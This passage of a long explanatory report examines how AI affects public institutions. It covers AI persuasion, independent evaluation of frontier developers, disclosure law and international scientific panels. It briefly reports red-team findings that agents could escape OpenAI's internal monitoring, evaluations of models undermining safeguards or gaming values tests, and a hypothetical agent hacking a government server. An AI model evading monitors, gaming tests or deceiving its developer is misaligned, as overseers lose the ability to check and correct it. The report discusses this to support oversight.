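But participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to a model about politics and were paid for it. In ordinary life most people would ignore the invitation, and those who accepted would also hear from the other side. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues took this into account in a 2025 study with 10,417 participants. Chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once they had people's attention. Including the cost of reaching people, the researchers estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48–74 per voter persuaded, compared with about $100 for traditional methods, though campaigns could expand traditional methods much more easily. On these figures, chatbots are only a somewhat cheaper form of advertising. The participants were also ordinary members of the public, and a regulator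 who knows the subject and hears from lobbyists every week may be harder to persuade.

Some researchers think the field exaggerates the danger of misinformation. Ceren Budak and colleagues argued in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (2024) that most people see little false content online, and that exposure is concentrated among a small fringe who often look for it. If so, making false content easier to produce may change little, because it was never scarce. This is a good argument about voters but a weaker one about officials, because a committee that invites evidence has to deal with whatever it receives, including invented studies that a voter could ignore.

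AI can also persuade people of things that are true. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered those reasons with evidence, reduced their belief by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true and none as false. In a follow-up with 955 people, Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) again found that the conversations reduced belief, whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

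Conversations with AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In January 2026 Costello and colleagues published experiments in which 2,724 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model argued either for or against the theory. A version without safeguards was about as effective at strengthening belief as at weakening it, and the standard version did nearly as well. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. The effect of a persuasive model therefore depends heavily on the instructions of whoever controls it.

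The philosophical paper *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts a further problem if AI becomes far more persuasive than people without becoming equally truthful. People often treat being convinced by an argument as evidence that its conclusion is true. If AI can make any conclusion sound convincing, being convinced is no longer evidence, even when the argument is sound. Officials who realised this might sensibly stop listening to arguments from strangers, including good ones.

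The evidence on cognitive offloading is newer. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomised trials in which people who had used AI, once they lost access to it, did worse and gave up sooner than people who had worked alone. Randomisation makes this stronger evidence than earlier surveys, which found that heavy users of AI scored lower on critical thinking but couldn't show which caused the other. The trials used short tasks, however, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of humanlike AI, notes that researchers have yet to establish whether conversational AI causes lasting offloading. A policy analyst who has relied on a chatbot for two years may have lost some skill, or may have spent the time saved on harder questions.

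When people searched for one of the invented studies in the Australian submissions, Google's AI summary sometimes described it as real, and in some cases both Google and ChatGPT cited the parliamentary submission as their source. Anyone who used those tools to check the reference could have found apparent confirmation that came entirely from the original mistake.

Using AI can make people's ideas more alike. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, about 300 people wrote short stories. Those who got ideas from a language model wrote better stories, but their stories were more similar to each other. If several regulators asked the same model to list the risks of a new system, they might all overlook the same one. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025), by contrast, argues that putting specialised knowledge into a common form helps people combine ideas from fields that rarely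 interact, and both effects could occur at once.

### Erosion from within

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) argues that ordinary, successful use of AI is enough to damage institutions, whereas much of the damage described above would require misuse or a mistake by an AI system. The two law professors call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that institutions such as courts, universities and the press work because people in them build up expertise, argue over decisions and answer to one another. In their view, AI systems weaken expertise when staff hand over skilled work, cut short the arguments in which people notice moral questions, and replace conversations between colleagues.

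A junior official who reads 2,000 public comments learns which objections keep coming up and may change a supervisor's mind. Software can give the agency a summary in a minute, but the official then learns much less. Hartzog and Silbey would see the time saved as a loss, but *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* treats it as a gain because staff who spend less time on duplicates can spend more on serious objections.

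Hartzog and Silbey give reasons to expect institutions to decline but don't measure how fast this happens or compare institutions that use AI with similar ones that don't. Their argument also doesn't fully support their conclusion. Institutions have survived other tools that took over skilled work, and an agency can require staff to read a random sample of comments themselves. It is easier to accept the narrower claim that an agency can lose the ability to judge while its work appears to improve. The US aviation regulator lost some of its ability to check aircraft after delegating the work to Boeing's employees, with no AI involved.

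### Which inputs AI has already changed

People have documented changes in what officials receive far better than changes in what officials and voters then do.

| Input | Documented or measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Legislators answer AI-written letters almost as often as human ones | AI-written letters change how legislators vote |
| Public comments | Campaigns have sent comments in the names of people who deny writing them, though AI's part is often unclear | AI-written comments overwhelm agencies or decide rules |
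| Testimony and recordings | Invented studies have reached parliamentary reports, and a court has received a fake video | Officials stop believing genuine recordings |
| News | Newspapers print undisclosed AI-written text, and chatbots give wrong answers about voting | The public becomes worse informed overall |
| Staff analysis | Agencies sort comments with AI, and a paid report contained invented references | Staff lose the ability to judge evidence |

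The California air board case comes closest to showing that such a campaign changed a decision, but nobody knows how the board would have voted without the emails. None of the documented cases involved a rule on AI. AI companies have the money and tools to run such a campaign, and so do their opponents. In the 2017 net neutrality dispute, both sides filed millions of fake comments.

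## How disclosure and independent evaluation make claims about AI credible

An official can check a suspicious letter by telephoning its supposed sender, but claims about a frontier model are harder to check because the developer holds most of the evidence, including training records, logs, internal test results and unreleased models. The Medicare portal breach became known only because OpenAI searched its own records. A developer can make its claims more credible by publishing its evidence or showing it to an evaluator whom outsiders already trust.

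### What silence reveals

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, showed that companies may reveal bad news even when no law requires it. Suppose AI developers' models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer can publish its true score or stay silent, but can't lie. If nobody published, people would assume that every model scored 50, the average, so developers with scores above 50 would gain by publishing. People would then assume that the silent ones averaged 25, and developers with scores between 25 and 50 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

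In practice, only some companies disclose voluntarily. Alan Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings sold in American supermarkets before and after the law required nutrition labels. The low-fat dressings already carried labels, but many fattier ones didn't. When the law required labels on all of them, the fattiest lost customers, so shoppers had not fully worked out that a missing label suggested a fattier dressing.

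The theory makes four assumptions, all doubtful for AI: people know the developer has a result, publishing it has few drawbacks, lies get caught, and people treat silence as a bad sign.

A developer's silence doesn't prove that it got a bad score if it might not have run the test. Ronald Dye worked out the consequences in 1985. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that a quarter of developers have no score. Developers with scores above 33 publish them, and the rest stay silent. Half of the silent developers are untested and would average 50 if tested, while the other half have bad scores, averaging about 17. People who reason correctly will estimate each silent developer's score at about 33, which benefits a developer whose real score is 5. This also gives developers a reason to avoid tests they might fail, or to run them secretly.

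Developers can also have legitimate reasons to withhold evidence. A description of how a model could help someone make a weapon might itself help someone make one, and training details are useful to competitors. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is withholding evidence for these reasons or because the evidence is embarrassing.

People also tend to judge undisclosed information too favorably. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) ran a game in which one player saw a secret number and could show it to another, who had to guess it. Players usually hid low numbers, and guessers who saw nothing guessed too high on average.

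Developers sometimes publish unflattering news about themselves. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of a 186-page document, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the software it uses to screen for chemical and biological dangers. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A company might disclose such things because it is honest, because it expects the news to leak, or because admitting one fault makes the rest of the report more believable. Whatever the reason, readers can't infer from one admission that the company has disclosed every problem.

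### Why it matters who chooses the evaluator

Suppose people think a new model is 80% likely to be safe. A good evaluator clears 95% of safe models and only 10% of dangerous ones. If it clears this one, their confidence should rise to about 97% by Bayes' rule. An evaluator afraid of losing its client might clear 60% of dangerous models, so the same verdict should raise their confidence only to about 86%.

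Letting a developer choose among evaluators can make a favourable verdict less reliable, even if every evaluator is honest. If a developer could privately try five good evaluators whose mistakes were unrelated, and publish only the most favourable verdict, a dangerous model would have a 41% chance of being cleared by at least one of them. A published clearance would then justify about 91% confidence that the model is safe, instead of 97%.

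Bond ratings offer some evidence that who pays an evaluator affects its judgments. Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated in 1970, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's between those years, and that Standard & Poor's ratings rose to match once it charged the companies too.

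According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic agreed in September 2026 to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but said that pooled or government funding would be better.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this problem comes from a two-year randomised trial of pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports the results. The state required heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Auditors could lose their licence for filing false reports, but they had a more immediate reason to please the plants, which chose and paid them.

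The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 plants, and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant couldn't reward a favourable report.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks more closely earned more.

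The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. The researchers took separate readings there too, to check whether the auditors' reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

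The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. Honest reports therefore helped because the regulator acted on them.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks, or back-checks without random assignment. The trial also involved hundreds of plants, many auditors and a pollutant that two people with the same instrument could measure.

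AI evaluation has few of these features. Developers choose their evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this was a concern, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators are funded in different ways. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit, is funded by donations and accepts no pay for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. No fund pays all evaluators, and nobody routinely repeats a random sample of their tests.

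Evaluators have no settled way to measure the danger from AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims. Companies rarely make claims precise enough to test, and a model that does well on a test of its values may have learned only to do well on the test. Two AI evaluators may therefore disagree even if both did competent work, whereas a back-check of a pollution audit in Gujarat could prove the auditor wrong.

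### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), both companies also signed the White House accord, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside evaluators.

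During the negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. One source said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

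On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access to roughly the same information as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team's six members have company computers and office space. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs approval to publish. NDTV reports that evaluators in a middle tier see more than SecureBio does and can publish without approval.

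OpenAI announced four agreements a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the safeguards on them, and Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

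The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to internal risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed questions, models and periods, over four months | A handful of models and selected tests and records, over six weeks |
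| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | Controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow, and METR can challenge it in public | Confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public material, and Transluce can say whether this affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce is taking no payment, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He still welcomes the projects as a first step, since no law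 forced OpenAI to agree to them.

The rules about Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees could matter more than the rules about documents. Apollo can speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, although it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can't publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo may therefore be unable to speak to an employee who knows about a problem, and the employees it does speak to know that OpenAI chose them.

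Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. In terms of disclosure theory, this right makes silence easier to interpret, because a reader who sees that Apollo asked for a record and OpenAI refused knows that the record exists and can be more suspicious than a reader who sees nothing.

Developers have reason to be cautious, because evaluators who work at two companies could carry secrets from one to the other, and evaluators may have weaker security than the developers. METR reported that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in 2026, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. One remedy under discussion was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would also prevent the same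 people from applying the same standards to rival companies.

### What METR added, and what readers can't check

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk from its models several times since October 2025. It has mostly agreed with the overall rating but criticised the argument for it. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident in the rating if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

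In May METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. It again agreed with the rating but found that the published evidence did not adequately support it. METR then published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. In October METR was harsher about the August report, which it called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Its best guess was that the risk from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm.

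An independent reviewer who agrees with Anthropic's risk rating for a different reason provides useful information. Low risk that depends on a model's limited capabilities will end when those capabilities improve, whereas a safeguard might keep working. Officials who read only Anthropic's conclusion would not know whether they were relying on limited capabilities or on a safeguard.

METR's critical reviews also make its favourable judgements more believable, because an evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have criticised it. Anthropic gave METR more access after the May review, which is some evidence that evaluators don't automatically lose their role when they criticise a company. But METR and Anthropic agreed on the level of risk in these three reviews, and nobody yet knows how either would behave if METR concluded that Anthropic had to withdraw a profitable model.

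Outsiders have also found faults that developers had missed. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the two testers started, but has since extended monitoring to every such run of its most capable models. Findings like these are stronger evidence that outside evaluation is useful than a verdict on overall risk, because engineers can reproduce a flaw in a monitoring system and then fix it.

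METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows that an outsider can learn a lot about a company's work but may be able to share little of it. Researchers spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR widened the range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for doubts about the measure itself.

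Anthropic's documentation had earlier given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive.

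METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which it could not have known from the public version alone.

Readers can't repeat METR's analysis because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the decision by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

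The second reason is serious. If the danger is that AI improves too quickly, publishing how to improve it faster adds to the danger. But Anthropic would gain from secrecy even without that danger, so outsiders can't learn much about its motives from the redactions.

Cotra wants developers to publish the evidence itself, because other researchers can't develop better standards if they see only an evaluator's opinion. Her argument and McCandlish's are strongest for different kinds of evidence, so they conflict less than they seem to. A competitor would learn little about training from a transcript of an agent deceiving its user, but could learn a great deal from a breakdown of which research methods work best.

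When evidence must stay private, an evaluator can at least say how much the omission matters, so that readers know how far they are relying on its judgement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. For the November assessment, METR said that the redactions did include information important to its conclusions.

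Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. McCandlish had already announced that the company was preparing its own analysis, so METR may have influenced the timing more than the conclusion.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator who can read every document may still need an employee to explain which ones matter. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about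 safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, they said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. All three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, according to Mowshowitz.

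Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or the researchers are right, because they haven't seen what the researchers shared or the rules that applied to it. An employer can reasonably dismiss someone for giving away secrets that have nothing to do with safety. But if the researchers did no more than answer an evaluator's questions frankly, OpenAI punished the behaviour that outside evaluation depends on. A manager and a researcher could also honestly disagree about whether a training detail was relevant to safety.

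Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, some colleagues who stayed may say less to evaluators because they fear a frank answer could get them fired. Clear written rules about what employees can tell evaluators would help, and OpenAI's November agreements include some. But the three former researchers object that the new arrangements make it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

That same week David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, announced his resignation. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, quotes his argument that people should look beyond specific rules and laws to the companies' culture. His argument is a fair warning about legal protections, which usually compensate employees after a dismissal and can't make managers want to hear bad news.

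### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now reduce developers' freedom to stay silent, though one had yet to take effect in December 2026.

| | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Protection for employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Safety staff who report to managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities |
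| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | None beyond the state's general whistleblower law |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | "Without undue delay", with deadlines of 2 to 15 days in a voluntary code | People who report breaches, since August 2026 |

SB 53 addresses several of the problems with voluntary disclosure. Large developers have to publish their safety plans and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments that states how far outside evaluators were involved. They can't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but they have to describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

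The law defines a critical incident narrowly. The definition includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into a government server without injuring anyone might not count. California can still act on such incidents. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

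SB 53 also does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee can safely report. The law would protect a researcher who told the attorney general about a catastrophic danger, but one who told METR the same thing might have to rely on other laws or on the company's agreement with METR. State legislators could close this gap by adding approved evaluators to the list.

New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish yearly reports. The law sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

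The EU relies more on private disclosure to officials. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk have to assess that risk and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers that sign the code of practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, also promise to use independent outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The Commission can demand information and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The information is useful to European officials, but the public doesn't automatically see it.

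American law could still change. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. One set of national rules would be simpler to follow, but whether it led to more disclosure would depend on which requirements Congress kept.

### Evaluators who work for governments

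Several governments have set up their own testing bodies. In 2023 Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in its Commerce Department. Both began by testing models under voluntary agreements, so, like METR, they needed the developers' cooperation. The EU's AI Office has legal powers but needs technical help, and METR provides some of it.

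Money is part of the problem. METR recently raised more than three times what Australia gave its AI Safety Institute. Governments also struggle to match AI companies' salaries. They can hire outside specialists for particular tests, but they need enough expertise of their own to notice a contractor's poor work, as the aviation regulator's dependence on Boeing showed.

In 2025, METR advised the US government to prepare to require reports on the largest training runs, outside oversight of developers' safety plans, and stronger security. It also wanted the government to measure how far the leading developers had automated their research. The November assessment measured this at one company, by invitation. A government with the power to demand the data could measure it at every leading developer, and could examine the evidence that Anthropic kept from the public.

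Nuclear regulation offers a model for funding independent evaluation of AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear plant and moves them to another site after several years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. It recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry, but companies can't choose their inspectors or withhold the fees after a bad report. An AI regulator could collect a similar levy and use it to pay evaluators such as METR and Apollo.

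Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them specialise in one type of risk. A regulator could still choose the evaluator, either directly or at random from those qualified for a particular test.

Government control has its own risks. Officials may want to protect a national champion or keep a model's abilities secret for military use. Americans who distrust the current administration may also discount its evaluators' findings. Private evaluators with a right to publish would give people a second opinion.

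Back-checks may be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to adopt. A government institute could choose a fifth of an evaluator's tests at random, repeat them on the same version of the model, and publish how often the results matched. This would work only for tests with repeatable results, such as tests of whether an agent can escape a monitoring system. For judgements about overall risk, the institute could give a second team the same evidence but not the first team's conclusion.

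## Scientific panels, shared measurements and scenarios

Evaluators can tell officials a great deal about one model or company, but officials also have to fit each finding into a broader understanding of what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what could go wrong next. Psychologists call such an understanding a shared mental model when several people hold it. Governments and researchers have tried to build one for AI with scientific panels, common measurements and scenarios.

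### Whether a shared picture helps

Leslie DeChurch and Jessica Mesmer-Magnus combined 65 studies of teams in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010). They found a correlation of about 0.38 between how well a team organised its knowledge and how well it performed, which means the two share roughly 14% of their variation. The relationship remained after they controlled for team members' behaviour and motivation.

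Team members can organise their knowledge by sharing the same understanding of the task or by learning who knows what. Knowing who knows what was more closely related to performance. This suggests that overseers don't all need to become experts on AI. Services Australia's staff could have handled OpenAI's email well without understanding AI agents if they had known who in government would recognise what it described.

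The studies mostly covered small teams with a common goal, many made up of students or military crews in simulators. A team's clearer picture of its work may also be a result of its success rather than the cause. Regulators in rival countries are not a team in this sense, so the research supports shared mental models for AI oversight only by analogy.

### Two scientific panels

In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England asked for a scientific assessment of advanced AI. Britain commissioned it, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and hosts part of its secretariat in the AI Security Institute. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February. More than 30 writers, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had full control of the text.

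Governments nominate advisers to this report, but not its writers. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) report 29 nominees from countries and one each from the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The advisers comment on drafts, as do companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the writers decide which comments to accept. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, where most of these companies are based.

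The writers handle dissent mainly by describing uncertainty in the text. The report also carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including the chair. Contributors included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society gradually, and Eli Lifland, who helped write a scenario in which AI changes society within a few years. Their participation is a good sign, but a reader can't tell which sentences, if any, they objected to.

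The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives governments more say over who serves on it. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. The secretary-general recommended 40 of them, and in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 to three-year terms. They serve as individuals and don't represent their governments.

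The UN approved its 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The UN's record of the meeting shows that the objections concerned the UN's mandate and one of the nominees rather than science. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, citing ties to the Russian state and a role in managing a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but urged the members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and manage differences of opinion.

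The panel wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks and released it on 1 July. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and one of the panel's co-chairs, told reporters at the launch that the report was "the minimum we all agree on", according to a UN transcript. She said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. A full report is due in 2027.

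Neither panel makes policy recommendations. Bengio, who chairs the first and co-chairs the second, said at the launch that recommendations would politicise the UN panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Governments discuss policy separately in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva the following week. IISD reported that the secretary-general, António Guterres, named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities there. The separation is hard to maintain. At the launch, Ressa came close to making a recommendation when she described the "most urgent governance shift" in the report, from policing individual posts to regulating the systems that spread them.

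*First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, welcomes the panel's report as a common starting point, especially for poorer countries. It cites UN figures showing that 118 countries had taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance. It also notes that the panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and one American foundation, and that its mandate excludes military AI. The panel therefore can't help the United States and China settle what they meant by human control of military decisions.

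In *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus*, Knight argues that governments already agree on many of the problems and mainly lack the means to test companies' claims themselves. A panel that reviews published research can't provide those means, because much of the important evidence is unpublished.

Agreement between the two panels may reasonably make officials more confident in a conclusion, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups, because the panels share a chair and draw on much of the same research. The American government, which has more power over frontier developers than any other government, has not backed either panel.

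### The evidence dilemma

Both panels organise their advice around what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work or do harm, and governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio said at the UN launch that research on jobs, for example, takes one or two years, by which time companies have released much more capable models.

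In an invented example, an official must decide whether to restrict a new kind of AI agent now or wait a year for conclusive evidence about whether it is dangerous. The official thinks there is a 30% chance that it is. Restricting a safe agent would cause a loss of 10, and harm from a dangerous one would be a loss of 40. Restricting the agent now has an expected loss of 0.7 × 10, or 7. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.3 × 40 × q, or 12q, where q is the chance that a dangerous agent does its harm before the evidence arrives. Waiting is better only if q is below about 58%.

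Suppose the official can lift the restriction after a year, which reduces the loss from restricting a safe agent to 2. Acting now then has an expected loss of 1.4, and waiting is better only if q is below 12%. Governments can therefore make early action much easier to justify by giving rules an end date.

Governments can also get evidence sooner. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding strong evidence before any regulation favours delay, partly because the industry influences what evidence exists. They want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and report risks.

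People can say of almost any unproven harm that it will be too late to stop it once there is proof, so the dilemma can't be used to decide which dangers to take seriously. Officials still have to estimate something like q for each danger, and experts disagree about it.

### What the climate panel achieved

A journalist at the UN launch compared the new panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two UN bodies founded the IPCC in 1988. Volunteer scientists at the IPCC review climate research every five to seven years, and governments approve the summary line by line. In 1995 the IPCC reported a "discernible" human influence on the climate. It became more confident with each later report, and in 2021 it called human influence "unequivocal". Over those 26 years, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half.

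Emissions might have risen further without the IPCC, though there is no way to test this. Governments signed the UN climate convention two years after the IPCC's first report. But they have since accepted the same facts for decades without doing what most of their scientific advisers think necessary. AI panels may face a harder task, since the technology can change more in one year than the climate does in ten.

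Governments approve the summaries of IPCC climate reports line by line, which makes it difficult for them to disown the findings later but also lets them remove inconvenient ones. One of the 2014 reports included figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, but governments cut those figures from the summary. Bengio mentioned this kind of wrangling as a reason to separate science from policy at the UN.

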